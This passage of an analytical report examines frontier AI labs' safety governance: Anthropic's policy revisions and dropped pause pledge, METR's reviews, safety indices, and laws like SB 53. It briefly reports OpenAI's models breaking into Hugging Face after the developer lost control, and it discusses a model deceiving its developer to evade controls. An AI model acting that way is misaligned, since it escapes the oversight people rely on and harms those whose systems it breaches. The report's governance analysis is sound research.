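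Employees can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. Complaints about the officer must also be able to reach a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, as OpenAI's agreements could until 2024. It has not promised to publish how many reports it receives.

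Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. It has appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to the Trust. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Its power is strongest when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models pose similar risks, because both the board and the Trust must then approve the report.

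However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". For now, Anthropic depends heavily on its founders' convictions, although professionalization was supposed to make that unnecessary.

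About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers do not judge whether its decisions were safe. Haddon-Cave criticised military auditors for the same narrow focus on compliance.

### A costly safeguard with an unnoticed gap

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had designed for the known-weapons threshold. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed that threshold, though it had not established this. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block help with such weapons. That January, Anthropic's researchers had reported that an early version increased the computing power needed by about 24% and refused slightly more ordinary requests. The policy therefore made the company use scarce computing power and annoy some customers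 before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous, though a pause would have been a much greater sacrifice.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the personal blog ai.rud.is, which summarized the 186-page document in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

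Anthropic's rules were better at making it disclose the gap than at helping it find the gap. The policy requires the company to report notable departures from the safeguards it has described, so the public learned of the gap through a formal process. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to disclose them all. But the company relied on a partly missing safeguard for eleven months, and the anonymous reporting channel could not help because nobody had noticed the gap.

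### The promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

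On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will wait until it matches them.

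Neither promise covers a close race in which one of the leaders is careless, although Anthropic says it is preparing for that situation. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice to its managers.

Anthropic's main reason for the revision is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a product of more than two years' experience with the policy. The revision added Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

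Critics answer that a rule doesn't constrain a company that changes it once it starts to restrict what the company does. A promise to pause matters mainly when rivals are close, because that is when pausing would set the company back. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so it could have foreseen this problem when it made the promise. By Barkett and colleagues' test, a revision justified by competition looks more like drift than learning.

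Anthropic can reply that the promise had not yet required it to do anything, since it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It also changed the text openly, which is better than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it. Its argument about rivals also deserves to be taken seriously, because a pause that merely handed the lead to a careless company could increase the total danger. But that risk depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and launched its next flagship model in September, so a short pause does not necessarily make a lab fall behind the leaders.

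The February rewrite was one of eight revisions in less than three years, and they did not all go in the same direction.

| Revision | Change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Looser, though Anthropic said the old interval had crowded out better testing |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Looser, about a week before that standard first took effect |
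| February 2026 | Ended the unilateral promise to pause and introduced Risk Reports | Looser about stopping, stricter about disclosure |
| April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Required fewer staff to receive the full Risk Report, but required disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

Until July, Anthropic promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 people, partly because of "the company's ongoing growth", and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. At a company of 5,000, 200 people would be 4% of staff. The restriction is understandable, since it is hard to keep secrets among thousands of employees. But Anthropic relies on readers of the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and it now has to give the full report to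 fewer people.

### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic says the automated-research threshold has been difficult to define. One way to cross it is for AI to progress twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares a year's improvement. If models normally became nine times better in a year, by some measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times better to cross the threshold.

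In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. This is a defensible way to define runaway improvement, but Anthropic made the change five weeks before publishing a report that judged its own models against the definition.

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private report, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would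 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report therefore understated how close the company was to the threshold, although its figure was within the range of honest estimates.

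| Date in 2026 | Assessment of the threshold |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic tells the public that the speed-up is less than twofold |
| Early November | In an amended prospectus, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its view that the July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, but is uncertain |
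| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met it |

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, while the Mythos assessment concerned a single model.

METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered more recent work. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The public can read these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.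 McCandlish agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

Anthropic did give reviewers more access over the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. For the November study, METR had internal data and interviews with staff. This scrutiny is unusually deep for an AI lab, and it led to an unwelcome correction within three months.

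Crossing the threshold makes an outside review compulsory when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic had therefore been deciding for itself whether it had reached the point at which outsiders must check its work. Nobody has shown that it skewed its August estimate to avoid a review, and it had brought in METR before it had to. But crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to pause. Under the old policy, meeting a threshold would have raised the question of whether the required safeguards were ready and, if they weren't, whether to pause.

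### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it registered its share sale as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must legally balance profit against a stated public purpose. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", along with more ordinary warnings. Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them concerning AI itself, including self-improvement and autonomous behaviour.

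Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of a safety culture, because companies also include them to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks this prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company, plans to use its AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does, which fits the February revision. In September Dario Amodei had publicly called on the industry to slow down.

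The amended filing also shows how expensive a long delay could be. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Anthropic presumably has to pay much of this whether or not a safety review delays its next model, so its growth plans have created production pressure that the early company did not have.

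### Weaker norms, a weaker policy or new critics?

There is little evidence that Anthropic's informal norms have weakened. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. They know more than outsiders do, but they are five people, and their account does not show how often staff now ignore concerns they would once have raised. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told the audience at the stock exchange that its "safety-first" culture set it apart, but she had shares to sell, so her testimony is no stronger than theirs.

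Resignations are hard to interpret too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers had left both Anthropic and OpenAI in the same week of February, shortly before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, warning that it was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. In November he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI that improves itself. His objection is mainly to what Anthropic is trying to build, and he could be right even if all his colleagues followed the safety policy.

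The written policy has become weaker on one point, since Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it cannot make its own models safe enough. It has become stronger on disclosure and outside review. These changes don't necessarily reflect staff attitudes. The board approved them, and could have done so even if the staff were as worried as they were in 2021.

Some former allies have also changed their view of Anthropic's strategy. For most of its history, the company counted technical researchers and policy experts who work on AI safety among its closest supporters. Nolan reports that some prominent figures in the field openly broke with Anthropic in the months before the share sale and now see it as a threat. Outsiders seldom see a company's daily habits, so their change of mind is weak evidence about its culture.

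Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Researchers can judge a lab this way because it is ahead, even if it has become no less careful. Anthropic has built powerful models while warning about them since its early years. Many safety researchers accepted this when they thought a careful lab at the frontier would restrain the others, but some now think Anthropic is making all the labs move faster.

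Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had sought a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remained true to its vision. Some evidence suggests that others followed its example. GovAI writes that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the strategy also depended on a careful lab being able to succeed commercially, and in February Anthropic decided that it could not promise to stop on its own.

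## What do headcounts and outside scores show across labs?

The simplest way to compare labs is by the share of their employees who work on safety, but nobody agrees on whom to count. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called her count "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, puts the total at about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4%. It gives roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

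Mentat notes that the column leaves "safety" undefined. Anyone would count researchers who study whether models deceive people, but it is less clear whether to count engineers who block abusive chats or lawyers who check that the company follows its own framework. Including them can make a lab's total many times larger. Daniel Kokotajlo counted about 16 people working on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI in 2024, compared with the 200 or so in 2026. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff in between, but the two figures probably cover different jobs, so they don't show that the team grew twelvefold.

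AI companies could publish their safety headcounts, but most have not. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, surveyed labs for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) report card and asked how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, and the index published no answers from Google DeepMind. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of current products.

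Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret. Suppose a lab grows from 500 employees, 50 of them safety staff, to 4,000 employees, 200 of them safety staff. The share falls from 10% to 5%, although the safety team is four times as large. If most of the new employees sell existing products, the safety staff may have more time for each model than before. But if releases have risen from four a year to 40, the number of safety staff per release has fallen from 12.5 to 5.

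Total headcount can also change quickly. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), and more than 5,000 by November. It would have needed two and a half times as many safety staff to keep them at the same percentage of employees.

Counting publications avoids the argument about job titles. *how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic. But the classification used only titles, and work that stops a bad release may never be published.

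### Grading the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The overall score gives equal weight to four areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process.

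Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, came third with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI deliberately set an ambitious standard and accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, so most could do much better without inventing anything.

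Most of the twelve labs did very badly on risk culture, and even the higher marks are weak evidence of how people behave. Anthropic earned half marks for requiring regular information security training, and xAI earned the same for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

A company can behave worse than its safety framework suggests. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published the month after Grok 4's release.

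A company's conduct can also be better than its score. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, yet in October 2026 Anthropic let METR publish a critical review without redactions. The scores predate Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure conduct more directly in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

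The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A zero doesn't show that a company left its models unprotected, because a company that keeps its defences secret to avoid helping thieves would score the same as one with no defences. Wang and colleagues' scores are therefore best understood as a measure of openness, which is only part of conduct. They conclude that companies should disclose how they keep their promises, in a form that others can verify.

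### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers (4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C) and averaged them. The table shows the results alongside those of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, and SaferAI's framework scores.

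| Company | Framework score | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No framework | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | 0.33 |

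Small changes in the scores mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its average dropped by 0.03, and the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous grade. The two sets of scores are also not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed frameworks.

A single grade can also hide changes in opposite directions. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, and reviewers praised the framework's detail and provisions for outside review.

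The index is most informative where it compares companies' policies with their conduct. The institute gave the whistleblowing policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 5.4 and 5.7 out of ten. But reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, citing, for example, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. This is some evidence of decoupling between policy and practice, although the reviewers relied on press reports and could not investigate the complaints themselves.

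Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the approach penalises open models. It told Axios that customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a reasonable reply to some of the tests of model behaviour, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in a separate set of tests of AI agents. Such tests measure a company's products and reveal little about how its staff treat risk.

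Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Some indicators seem to measure agreement or cooperation with the institute more than safety. One is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether it answered the institute's survey, which only five of the nine companies did.

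The index had mixed success in anticipating trouble. It ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment in July 2026, the month the company's models broke into Hugging Face. But the reviewers had noticed a related weakness. They criticised OpenAI for letting staff use a new model widely before outside testers had finished, and recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use earlier. The institute says its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

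### xAI and Meta

xAI grew very fast without building much formal process. It was incorporated in March 2023, and when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 the deal valued it at roughly $250 billion. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated public purpose, and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" and no internal body that advises on, audits or oversees safety decisions. xAI's framework does not say who makes those decisions or what must happen to a release if a model crosses a danger threshold. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to create nude images of others, including minors.

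Part of xAI's fall in the index may reflect missing information, because the company answered the previous survey but not the latest one. Its history is still evidence against the idea that growth alone professionalizes safety culture. It is weak evidence of dilution, because nobody has shown that xAI had strong safety norms to lose.

Meta was a huge social media company long before it published a framework for frontier AI. It failed the institute's first index, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, and has since risen to a D+. Its latest framework describes threats in more detail, and the company pays people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It is also developing a procedure for sending reports of safety breaches to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk.

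These changes look like late professionalization, but reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. They also criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage the reports that its new procedure is meant to collect.

### Do larger or older labs score better?

Neither larger nor older labs clearly score better. Anthropic is younger than OpenAI and Google DeepMind but scores higher than both in the index. Meta and Alibaba Cloud belong to much larger companies and score lower than all three. In SaferAI's study, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA all scored between 16% and 21%, well below Anthropic and OpenAI. A small lab could also score poorly, as Cohere did with 8%. Cohere had 275 employees in 2023 and Anthropic had 300, according to The Information, so their size at that time does not explain why Anthropic's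 framework later scored four times as high as Cohere's.

xAI received a failing grade even though Musk personally supported a Californian AI safety bill, so a founder's concern about safety doesn't guarantee a good grade. Founders' beliefs might still explain more, since Anthropic and OpenAI both began with worries about catastrophic risk.

The samples of nine and twelve companies are too small to show whether size or age matters. The companies also differ in country, product and how much they publish, and some labs may score better partly because they write a lot about safety. Tracking the same companies over time would be more useful, but the index has helped little with that so far. Anthropic's score hardly changed between December 2025 and July 2026, although it was hiring quickly and rewrote its main safety policy during that time. Its safety practices may have held steady, or the index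 may be too coarse to detect a change.

### Figures that labs do not publish

A staff survey, like the one Boeing gave the employees who represented its regulator, would measure safety culture more directly than any of these scores, but no comparable survey covers the AI labs. The institute has an indicator for whether employees feel safe reporting concerns, which it has to judge from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence.

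Labs could also publish how many releases their reviewers blocked and how many near misses staff reported, meaning failures that someone caught before they did harm. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish similar figures on internal whistleblowing each year, but its index records none for any of the nine AI companies. Safety headcounts would be more useful if labs divided them by type of work and gave the number of releases each team had to review.

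Outside auditors could collect some of this without making all of it public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the auditors ask every lab the same questions each year, they could compare a lab with its own past, which none of the current scores does well.

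## Do laws that require safety frameworks produce safety or paperwork?

Until 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets the state seek a penalty from a large developer that does not follow its published framework. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic passed that threshold after 2023, so its growth made it subject to those duties. The law makes some professionalization compulsory for any frontier lab that gets big enough.

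### What the laws require

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The company must publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

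New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

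The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter describes what to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
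| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Similar to California's | Write a framework, assess each model and report to the regulator |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely, though the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office, and in most cases outside evaluators |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
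| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Staff who report dangers | Special protection for those who work on serious risks | The state's general whistleblower law | The EU's whistleblower directive |

New York's maximum penalty seems to have fallen when the state amended the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations, but the firm's later alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, gives a cap of $1 million. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European maximum would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue.

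In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state with a law requiring safety frameworks. Companies are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, so three states could in practice set the rules for the country.

The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI rules, but KPMG (2026) warned in August that an executive order or the White House's policy framework could still lead to challenges. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden it.

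The European code is the only one of the three that deals with safety culture directly. One of its measures requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and it gives examples. Leaders explain the framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, and risk assessors are independent enough to be honest. Anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and somebody acts on those concerns. A lab that ran these surveys every year would have the evidence of safety culture that outsiders lack. But the code lists the surveys only as examples and does not require labs to publish the results. A lab could probably claim to meet the measure with a message from the chief executive and an annual reminder of its whistleblowing policy.

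### Making companies write their own plans

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) contrasts it with two older methods. A government can order every firm to use a particular technology, or it can set a limit on harm and let firms decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the government orders firms to study their own hazards and make a plan, but lets them decide what goes in it. American seafood processors, for example, must work out where contamination could occur in their plants and how they will control it.

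Coglianese and Lazer expected this kind of regulation to work best where firms differ too much for one technical rule and officials cannot easily measure the harm. Both are true of AI labs, and the labs know far more about their models than any official does. But firms may comply only superficially if careful planning does not serve their own interests, so the government has to be able to check the plans and how firms carry them out. A seafood company has a reason to plan carefully because it soon loses customers if it poisons them, but a lab that skimps on tests for help with biological weapons might lose nothing for years.

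Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to write safety plans can work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear found that factories reduced their toxic releases more in American states that required them to plan how to prevent pollution than in other states. However, a factory can measure what it releases, and its managers can save money by reducing waste, while an AI lab cannot count the catastrophes it has prevented.

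California's law provides little checking of developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly explained that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. New York has created an office to evaluate developers, with the power to write detailed rules. If the office hires people who understand the technology, New York's law should come closer to what the theory requires.

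### Compliance on paper

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on civil rights law gives reasons to expect paperwork. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she examined how American employers responded to laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what compliance meant. Many set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they took the law seriously but did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Edelman later found that judges had increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had helped define what the law required of them.

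The same thing could happen with SB 53, which requires labs to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The labs largely decide what those practices are, so if most of them write vague frameworks, a judge may come to see vagueness as normal.

Research on employers also suggests which structures are more likely to work. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied about 700 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making particular people responsible for progress did more. A safety framework that names who can stop a release may likewise achieve more than one that promises to train everybody.

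SB 53 also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to avoid firm promises, since the state can punish the lab for breaking its own framework but not for writing an undemanding one. Earlier drafts made this harder. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), one draft required labs to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The final law requires neither. Late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a list from the California Legislature.

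Some labs now keep two sets of promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI likewise has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. Keeping them separate makes sense because a lab can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking a penalty if it misses them. But the state may then be able to enforce only the more modest document. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy.

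### Why an enforceable promise may still help

A modest promise that the state can enforce may be worth more than an ambitious one that it cannot. Google defended its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. SB 53 would make that defence harder, because it counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google could argue that the public was helping to test the model, but that would be hard to argue about a product open to everyone.

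The duty also continues under new leadership. A new chief executive can rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. These disclosures would help outsiders apply Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a lab revises its policy because of new safety information or because of a rival. A lab can still weaken its framework as long as it gives a reason.

SB 53's protections for employees may prove more useful than its fines. The protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to correct it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the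 same way even without the report.

A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the company's response, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had used such a channel, their warning should have reached the directors within three months, provided it met the law's definition of a danger.

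*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The legislature removed contractors, though labs may well use them to test models. An engineer with no formal safety role also lacks the law's special protection, but can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law.

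### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has had a legally required review process for longer than any AI lab. In 2019, when it was called Facebook, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement, which lasts 20 years, requires the company to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions. An independent assessor examines the privacy programme, a board committee oversees it, and the chief executive must certify that the company complies.

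Meta built a large organisation to do this and says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy. But in 2023 the FTC accused it of failing to comply fully, citing gaps and weaknesses that the independent assessor had found. Meta called the accusation a political stunt. The assessor's findings count in favour of formal process, because someone with access to the programme found faults that Meta's certificates had not revealed.

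In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews, which covered privacy and harm to users and society. Human reviewers had previously had to approve products. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would increase risks.

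Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. This is a reasonable defence. A company that changes its products constantly cannot have an expert study every change, and Provan's permits showed that reviewing everything the same way can distract people from the dangerous cases. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

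If a product team's own answers determine whether a change is rated low-risk, the team partly controls how closely anyone examines it, as at Boeing with MCAS. Meta could still document a review of every product, so it might meet the wording of the settlement with much less human judgement. Nobody has published figures showing whether more harmful products got through after Meta changed its review process, so it is too early to dismiss the reviews as paperwork.

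### The first year under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. No public ruling has settled the dispute. Because a company is judged against a framework it wrote itself, unclear wording can work in its favour.

The first major test of incident reporting went badly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason for the state's position is in the law's definitions.

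| What a developer must report | How it applies to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured | Nobody was reported hurt |
| A catastrophe harms people or property | The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
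| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe | Arguable, but the law excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour |

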